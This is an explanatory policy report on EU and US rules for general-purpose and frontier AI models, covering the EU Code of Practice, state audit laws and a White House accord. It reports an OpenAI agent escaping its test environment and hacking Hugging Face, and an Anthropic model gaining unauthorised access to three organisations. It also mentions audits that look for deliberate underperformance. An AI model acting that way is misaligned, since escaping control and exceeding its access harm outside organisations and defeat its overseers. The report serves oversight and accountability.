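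France, Germany and Italy objected that November in a joint paper. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the underlying technology, and that model developers should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. In December 2023 the negotiators compromised on light duties for developers of all general-purpose models and heavier ones for developers of the most capable. Neither set of duties includes the quality management system that Article 17 requires for high-risk systems.

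### What every model provider must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives all providers of general-purpose models four duties:

- Keep technical documentation, including test results, and show it to the authorities on request.
- Give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

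Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Models that anyone may freely download, use and change are exempt from the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

None of these duties requires a provider to make a model safer. If a small model tends to invent criminal records for real people, its provider must help customers understand this limitation, but Article 53 does not require the provider to fix it.

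A company that adapts someone else's model rarely takes on these duties. Under guidelines from the European Commission, it becomes a model provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the model in the CV tool took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25. A firm that uses 10^21 operations to adapt it to CVs reaches one ten-thousandth of that threshold.

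### Extra duties for the most capable models

The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

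Article 55 requires these providers to test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its data centres against theft and attack. Systemic risks come specifically from the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread through products that other companies build on the model.

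The article does not specify who should do the testing or when a risk is acceptable. Much of that detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) contains ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Suppose the company that supplies the CV tool's language model is about to release a more powerful one. It would go through these steps:

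1. **Framework.** The company writes down how it will assess and limit systemic risks, and who is responsible. It must approve this document at least two weeks before release and send the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. **Identification.** It always has to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large cyberattacks; and manipulation of large groups or powerful people. It also looks for others, such as threats to privacy, and describes how each could happen.
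3. **Analysis.** It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. Its testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant criminals could.
4. **Acceptance.** It compares the results with risk levels it has defined in its framework, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable.
5. **Mitigation.** It may filter the model's answers, train it to refuse some requests or limit access to vetted users. Its security must at least withstand a group comparable to ten professional hackers with several months and €1 million.
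6. **Model report.** By the release date, it sends the AI Office its results, its reasons for going ahead and at least five random samples from each relevant test. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report.
7. **Incidents.** It reports serious incidents by the same deadlines as providers of high-risk systems, with an additional deadline of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

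The company sets its own limits in the fourth step, as the CV firm does under Article 9. Suppose it requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve 60% of a set of difficult hacking exercises. The new model solves 48%. With a safety margin of 10 percentage points, the company counts this as 58% and can go ahead. With 15 points, it would count as 63%, and the company would have to add the safeguards first. The chapter requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure.

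### When outsiders must test the model

Before release, the company must have independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, as well as adequate information security. The company must give them enough access, time and computing power. Under the chapter, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Where appropriate, access includes a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's dangerous knowledge if it refuses every dangerous question.

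There are two exceptions to the requirement for outside testing. The first applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For example, if a company's previous model scored 62% on a biology benchmark and its new one scores 60%, the company can skip outside testing for biological risk. It must also foresee no new way for the model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A flagship model that scores 75% would not qualify. This exception is mostly sensible, since evaluators are scarce and testing every small variant would waste their time. But any model released before the chapter's publication can serve as the comparison, even if nobody put it through the full process, as long as its provider has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe.

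The second exception applies when the company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. It can then release the model without an outside test, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The chapter sets no minimum fee for evaluators, so a company could offer poor terms and get no applicants. It would still have to explain to the AI Office why no outsider tested the model.

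Outsiders have other roles too:

| Outside work | When the chapter requires it | What can remove the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | For each systemic risk | A similarly safe model, or no qualified evaluator |
| Free access for evaluators after release | For an "adequate number" of them | A similarly safe model |
| Review of security | If the company's own expertise is inadequate | The company's judgement that its expertise is adequate |
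| Check of the whole risk process | "As appropriate" | The company's judgement that it is unnecessary |

The company may not retaliate against evaluators who are given access after release and follow the rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days, which makes it harder to hide an embarrassing result.

An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for its management, and the company does not control how it reaches its conclusions. It is unclear from the chapter whether a fee creates financial dependence. One contract among many probably does not, but a small laboratory that earns 70% of its income from one developer would be hard to call independent.

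### Why this is not an audit of the company

An external evaluator tests the model but does not check the company's conduct. The evaluator may find that the model gives little help with biological weapons without learning whether the company ignored an earlier, worse result, protected the model's parameters or reported incidents on time.

The chapter requires the company itself to check, at least every 12 months after release, whether it is following its framework. It lists third-party auditors among those who may share responsibility for risk, but only "if available". Illinois, by contrast, will require independent audits of compliance from 2028.

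The closest EU equivalent is the AI Office's reading of the model report. The company must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators. The random samples are especially useful because they help the Office check whether a summary matches the raw results. The Office can ask for more, but it is still reading material the company has prepared.

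### Who signed, and what it does in law

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories make no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not apply to them. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

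The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. This confirmation is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. According to the chapter, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties but must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The requirement to use independent evaluators comes from the code, while Recital 114 of the Act mentions "internal or independent external testing", so a non-signer such as Meta could argue that thorough internal tests are enough. The Commission might disagree, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

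CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the code's safety chapter could also shape what countries outside the EU expect of developers.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do it, after consulting the AI Board. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, and it can restrict or recall a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

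The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for the model's parameters, source code and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. Notified bodies, by contrast, get the parameters only as a last resort. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the Commission's tests, which prevents the developer from learning the questions and training the next version to answer them well.

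In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that its provider broke the law. When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they had with this or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement protects the experts' independence, but it may disadvantage many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, because developers already hire them.

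The AI Office has broad legal powers but a small staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that 36 people work in its evaluation unit. If six developers each released three large models a year and each evaluation took four people 20 working days, the evaluations would take 1,440 person-days, or about a year's work for seven people. The unit could manage that, but it also has to read reports and investigate incidents.

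### First use: OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer a request can receive another one, and then a fine.

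These questions became somewhat more urgent over the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and then sent formal requests. In September, a Commission spokesman said it could recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

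The Act may not cover such incidents. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press conclude that the Commission has no power over laboratory tests.

There are good arguments against that reading. The exemption ends when the model goes on the market, so it would not clearly cover later tests of a released model. Article 55 also requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development, which would mean little if development were wholly exempt. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions either, although the Act seems to use that phrase for planned trials, which would leave out an escape.

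OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the code, promising to manage risks before and after release. The promise helps the AI Office ask questions, but it cannot extend the law. If the lawyers are right, EU supervision under the Act would be weakest during the first tests of a new model, when its developer knows least about it. Lawmakers could fix this by limiting the exemption to tests that stay inside the laboratory.

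### What the model's developer must tell the firm that builds on it

The CV firm needs information from its model supplier to meet its own duties. Under Article 53, the supplier must tell the firm what tasks the model is meant for, how to integrate it, what kinds of data it was trained on, where the data came from and how the supplier selected them. This documentation should let the firm understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but the Act specifically requires evaluation results only in the separate file for the authorities. The supplier does not have to report in either file whether the model rates the same CV lower when it shows a career break, which is what the firm most needs to know.

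For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 25* also requires a written agreement between the firm and its supplier. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the Act specifies little about the agreement's contents beyond requiring it to reflect the state of the art and enable the firm to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms. A small firm has little bargaining power against a supplier with a large market share. If the supplier's documentation is poor, the firm can complain to the AI Office, which opened a channel for this in August.

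Sometimes the two companies have no contract. Schnurr describes firms that reach a model through a cloud service and deal only with the cloud company. AI agents complicate matters further because they may combine several models and use websites while they work. If a version of the CV tool looked up applicants online, the search results would influence the scores, but the search engine's operator might not know it was part of a hiring system.

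A combination of models can also behave in ways that none of them does alone, so Schnurr concludes that someone usually has to assess the whole combination. The Act gives this task to the firm that sells the high-risk system. That firm often cannot inspect the model's internals, and the model's supplier, which can, does not know how the firm uses the model.

Suppose the supplier updates its model to give more cautious medical advice, and the new version also starts to mark down CVs that mention an illness. The supplier's tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons don't detect this, because discrimination is not among the four risks that every signatory must examine. The firm's test on 8,000 applications was accurate only for the old version. The firm may not discover the change until after several months of rejections, even if both companies have done all the tests that the rules clearly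 require.

A good contract would prevent much of this. It could require the supplier to keep the old version available for, say, 90 days after each update, so that the firm can repeat its bias test before switching. Firms that build on a downloadable model already have this protection, because they can keep their copy unchanged for as long as they like.

Schnurr warns that suppliers might stop serving high-risk fields such as medicine if their duties are too heavy or too vague. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter duties. The warning is still plausible because the amended Act already lets the original provider of an AI system avoid helping by clearly ruling out high-risk uses.

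### Too weak or unworkable?

Critics who find outside evaluation too weak can point to the code's first draft, which, according to The Decoder, promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as one possible tester. In the final text, the company picks the evaluators, sets the risk levels and decides whether anyone should check its wider process. Others think the regulator is too passive. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

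Industry has made the opposite complaint. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The trade association CCIA Europe called the external risk assessments in an earlier draft burdensome. Developers also worry about security, because a stolen copy of a model without safeguards would be valuable to criminals.

Meta's objection to outside testing has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention external evaluators. But the code is voluntary, and Meta can propose an alternative. Cost is a weaker objection, because even if outside testing of a large model cost €2 million, that would be 0.4% of a €500 million training budget. Time is a bigger problem for a company that releases a new model every few months, although outside tests can run alongside its own.

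The code excuses companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. This addresses the best argument that the requirement is unworkable, which is that qualified evaluators are scarce. But this exception is also the easiest to abuse, because the company runs the search and judges who is qualified. The Commission may keep a standing list of independent experts for its own evaluations. If it also published a list of qualified evaluators available to developers, it could check whether a company that found nobody had really looked.

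## Which US laws and agreements require outside audits of frontier developers?

Illinois is the only US state that requires outside audits of frontier developers, and the duty starts in 2028. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but no independent body has to check whether they do. At the federal level, six companies have made a voluntary commitment to the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

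### The template the three states share

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of their wording. They deal with *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore doesn't cover wrongful rejections by a hiring tool, even if they affect a million people.

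*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, gives large frontier developers three main duties. They must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part in them. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone.

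The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its cybersecurity and its use of third parties to assess risks. On the last subject, the developer only has to describe its approach, so this is not an audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a "self-described policy commitment". For example, a developer could comply by writing that it hires outside testers every third year and then doing so.

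| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |

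In March 2026, New York's governor signed an amendment that replaced much of the state's AI safety law with text from California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that enforces the law and can write rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

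### How audits dropped out of the earlier bills

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required a yearly independent audit from January 2026. According to LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, the attorney general could have requested the auditor's unredacted report. A new state board would have set auditing standards.

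Auditors would also have had to answer a harder question under SB 1047 than they will in Illinois. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an auditor checking compliance would have had to consider whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, as well as whether they matched its own plan.

SB 53 was the narrower successor. In July 2025, *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed adding yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. By September the clause was gone, and the committee listed its removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1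 million. The bill's opponents included two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while Anthropic supported it.

In New York, the RAISE Act as introduced required developers to hire third-party auditors, but legislators removed this in an early amendment.

The shortage of auditors does not explain why California dropped its clause, which already allowed more than four years to prepare.

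### Who needs an audit in Illinois, and from when

The Illinois legislature passed the audit requirement with little resistance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House in May 2026. Levi and colleagues note that the law passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

The duty applies to large frontier developers, which are defined by thresholds for computation and revenue. The 10^26 threshold includes computation after the original training run. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to improve it with reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold. The $500 million revenue threshold includes affiliates, so a laboratory with revenue of $50 million could qualify if its parent company has revenue of $2 billion.

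The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A developer that already has a frontier model and first passes $500 million in sales during 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and have to hire an auditor from about April that year.

The law requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who began that day would have almost nothing to examine. The first useful reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

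Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. An audit done for Illinois will probably cover much of what a company does everywhere, and anyone can read the published version.

### What the auditor has to check

Law firms disagree about the scope of the audit. Cooley, Latham & Watkins, and Levi and colleagues describe it as covering compliance with the whole Act, while DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe it as covering only the section on frameworks.

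The enrolled text, which both houses passed, supports the narrower reading. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section sets duties on frameworks and transparency reports, requires developers to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use of their models, and bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports is in Section 15 and whistleblower protections are in Section 20, so the required audit does not directly cover either.

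The Illinois audit may cover incidents indirectly. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them, so an auditor could check the reporting deadline if the developer promised in the framework to meet it. The legislators may also have thought the audit was broader than it is, since another clause lets a federal regime replace the Illinois law only if that regime requires audits of incident reporting too.

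The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The Act defines neither term. Suppose a framework promises 40 safety tests before each release, and the developer runs 38 of them each time, or 95%. Most auditors would probably call this substantial compliance if the two missing tests repeated others, but the percentage would be misleading if they were the only tests on biological weapons.

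The auditor also has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them real power. This could be the most revealing part of the report. For example, an auditor might compare the date the head of safety approved each model with the date customers got it. If two of five approvals came a day after the release, the approval was a formality. However, DLA Piper points out that the Act does not define "internal controls", so an auditor could describe only the organisation chart.

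### Who may audit, and what they may see

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor doesn't need a license, though a draft federal bill that DLA Piper mentions would have the government license auditors.

The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The report must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest and explain the method, and the lead auditor must sign it.

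Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to meet these conditions at first. Traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence from the developers. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have long had such standards, but the Act names none for AI safety and, unlike SB 1047, creates no board to write them.

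The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These restrictions make sense for material that could help someone build a weapon or steal a model, but they would hinder an audit that has to compare several hundred test records. The Act does not specify who decides whether a restriction is excessive.

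### Does the state get the full report?

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Law firms differ on which version the developer must then give the state. According to Cooley, the developer must "provide the audit report" to the state, which suggests the full document. DLA Piper, Latham & Watkins, Morrison Foerster and Levi and colleagues all say the state gets a redacted copy.

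The enrolled text requires the developer to "transmit a copy of the redacted report" to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both may also request access to the report, but only "with redactions".

The Act exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, but this exemption does not give the state a right to demand the full report. It only protects a report the state already has, for example because a developer volunteered it or the attorney general obtained it in a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the report should exist if a court asks for it.

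The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain in general terms what it removed and why. If the auditor found that a company had skipped a test of whether its model could help someone modify a virus, the company could redact the details by arguing that they endanger public safety. The state would then learn that the company departed from its framework in one case, but perhaps not that the case involved viruses.

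This is a serious weakness, because the usual reasons for hiding information from the public are much weaker for the official who enforces the law. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see everything while the public saw a redacted version, and Illinois could have copied that clause. Whistleblower protections only partly make up for this, because they cover employees who work on critical safety incidents but probably not the outside auditor, whom the developer may bind to confidentiality.

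### What happens after a bad audit

The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to have an audit, publish a required document or report an incident, or that makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework. An unfavourable audit report is not itself an offence. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

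A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, which has revenue just above $500 million, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion. If a thorough audit costs $1.5 million, a developer could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the maximum fine. But few well-known companies would want the publicity, which is probably a stronger incentive to comply than the fine.

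Fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason to press for softer wording in audit reports, as it does with internal assessments. Cooley warns that an audit report could also become a roadmap for regulators, and suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege in the audit process.

### A developer can pass with a weak framework

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer does what its framework promises, not whether those promises would keep the risk low enough. The developer writes the framework and chooses its own thresholds. The California committee wrote in September 2025 that SB 53, which contains similar duties, "does not prescribe any particular standards".

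Suppose the company that supplies the language model in the CV tool has a new model that passes 10^26 operations. The company's framework promises extra safeguards against biological misuse once a model correctly answers 95% of a set of hard virology questions, on which human specialists average 60%. The model scores 91%, so the company releases it without the safeguards. The auditor confirms that the test took place, that the score is right and that the framework required nothing more, so the company has complied fully.

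A more careful rival sets its threshold at 50% and promises that outside experts will test each model for six weeks. Its model scores 55%, so the rival adds the safeguards. But the experts start late, and the rival releases the model after five weeks of testing. Its auditor may have to report a material deviation, and the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million because the rival broke its own framework.

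The supplier gets the better report even though its model is more dangerous. The rival also then has a reason to promise less. It can replace "six weeks" with "a suitable period" if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The auditor's recommendations would not solve this problem, since the Act calls only for advice on how the developer can better ensure compliance. Cooley expects AI audits to verify whether safeguards work, but in Illinois this depends on the developer's framework. For example, if the developer promises to test its safeguards every month, the auditor can check that it did, but the Act does not require the auditor to run such a test when the developer has made no such promise.

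There is still a good case for starting with compliance. As with bias in hiring tools, auditors have no agreed limit to apply. Letting them set one would give private firms, which the developers choose and pay, a power that legislators have been unwilling to use. Checking compliance can also help others judge adequacy. Without an audit, biologists and journalists cannot be sure that the supplier uses any threshold. Once an auditor has confirmed that it uses a 95% threshold, they can argue that this is too high.

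Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this general approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies gain the means to verify their claims. They call the law a critical first step but conclude that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

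The people who wrote the paper know its subject unusually well but are not detached from it. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. Their conclusion that verification needs strengthening carries more weight because they are criticizing a policy that one of them helped design.

Sceptics worry that such laws could falsely reassure the public. In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models. A clean audit of a weak framework could be even more misleading, since a reader who sees "substantially complied" in a headline may think the model is safe.

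Illinois could reduce this risk without setting thresholds of its own. The framework must already describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The law could require auditors to list where the framework falls short of those standards and practices, without issuing a pass or fail. The supplier's report would then include its 95% threshold and, for example, the fact that four of its five main competitors use 60% or less.

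### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The attack on Hugging Face that summer probably made outside checks seem more urgent in Washington, though Illinois's legislators had already voted.

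The accord reflects a different view of regulation from the one in Illinois. At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on some in early December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has committed to:

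- By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Under these dates, the first external auditors are in place a year before the Illinois requirement begins. Companies have only four weeks to choose an auditor, which probably favours firms that already work for them. The order is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any internal standards to audit.

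The commitments do not specify whether the auditor will test models, read documents or interview staff, or what standard a company has to meet. Stan notes that they set no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could keep the promise by hiring a firm on 30 December for a two-year study of its paperwork. The commitments also do not require companies to publish the results. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies face no penalties if they miss the dates.

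California's SB 53 could make the promises a little more enforceable because it already prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general might have a case if a company announced that an independent auditor had confirmed the safety of its models when the auditor had only read its policies. Missing a deadline would probably not be grounds for a case.

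The administration is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding accord would matter in Illinois, where developers can comply with the state's law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved as equivalent. Unlike California and New York, Illinois approves a federal regime only if it also requires independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster. Those audits must be substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter, so a federal rule that only required companies to hire an auditor would not qualify.

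## What should an audit of a frontier developer cover, and how far can it be trusted?

The White House accord does not specify what its auditors should examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal so far.

In their definition of a frontier AI audit, an independent auditor verifies whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. Suppose a developer says that it tested a model for biological risks for three weeks before release. The auditor could verify this by checking the dates in the test logs, but would need a standard to evaluate whether three weeks was long enough. The audit that Illinois will require consists mostly of verification.

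The lead author, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder put its funding at $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a research institute that plans a few pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain work if lawmakers adopted the proposal. They also have more experience with such reviews than almost anyone else.

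### Why audit the whole company?

Outside testers have mostly examined a single model shortly before its release. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which such a test could be accurate and still mislead people about the company:

- The company has other models. The public chatbot may have good safeguards while engineers use a stronger internal model with fewer filters and wider permissions.
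- The settings change. Switching on a new tool or relaxing a filter can make a product more dangerous even if the model inside it stays the same.
- Safe parts can combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help when a software agent splits the task into harmless-looking steps.
- Security is weak behind the product. A thief who copies the model's parameters can run it without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

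Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the summer's attack on Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research wants to place its own evaluators inside companies, so it has an interest in this argument. But the point about timing is hard to dispute, since a test just before release cannot prevent an escape that has already happened.

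The proposed audit therefore covers a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Governance here means who decides on releases, how the company responds to incidents and whether its culture tolerates cutting corners. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computation, so auditors can use hardware usage records to find a model the company hasn't disclosed. If the records account for only 90% of the computation the company's chips could have done, the other 10% may be idle time or an undisclosed training run.

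Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. California's and New York's laws do not cover the social harms. The proposal leaves out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, since these are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

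In a fixed amount of time, an audit that covers more must examine each part in less depth. A team with three months can test one model thoroughly or look briefly at eight departments. The paper accepts narrower audits if the auditors explain in their report what they left out.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own claims. The costs and dates below are the authors' rough estimates from January 2026.

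| Level | Duration | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Possibly several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with prompt investment |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Possibly several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with prompt investment |

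At level 1, the auditor examines one AI system, mostly by sending it questions and studying the answers. The company provides several versions of the model, lets the auditor switch off some filters, and supplies an organisation chart and written statements about training. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, tries for a while to break the safeguards, and interviews a few key people. Such an audit can reveal dangers that show up in standard tests, basic failures in safeguards, and obvious mismatches between the company's policy and its documents. It cannot rule out abilities that only a very skilled tester could bring out, models the company did not mention, or deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that the auditor found no evidence in three weeks that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is much weaker than concluding that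 it can't.

A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and examines both company practice and one or more systems. The company hands over samples of training and test logs, records of past incidents and release decisions, and its unredacted *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, checks that customers get the same model the auditor did, looks for signs that the model underperforms on purpose, and interviews staff in several departments. Such an audit can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and rules that staff ignore, but it can miss hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud and anything outside the sample.

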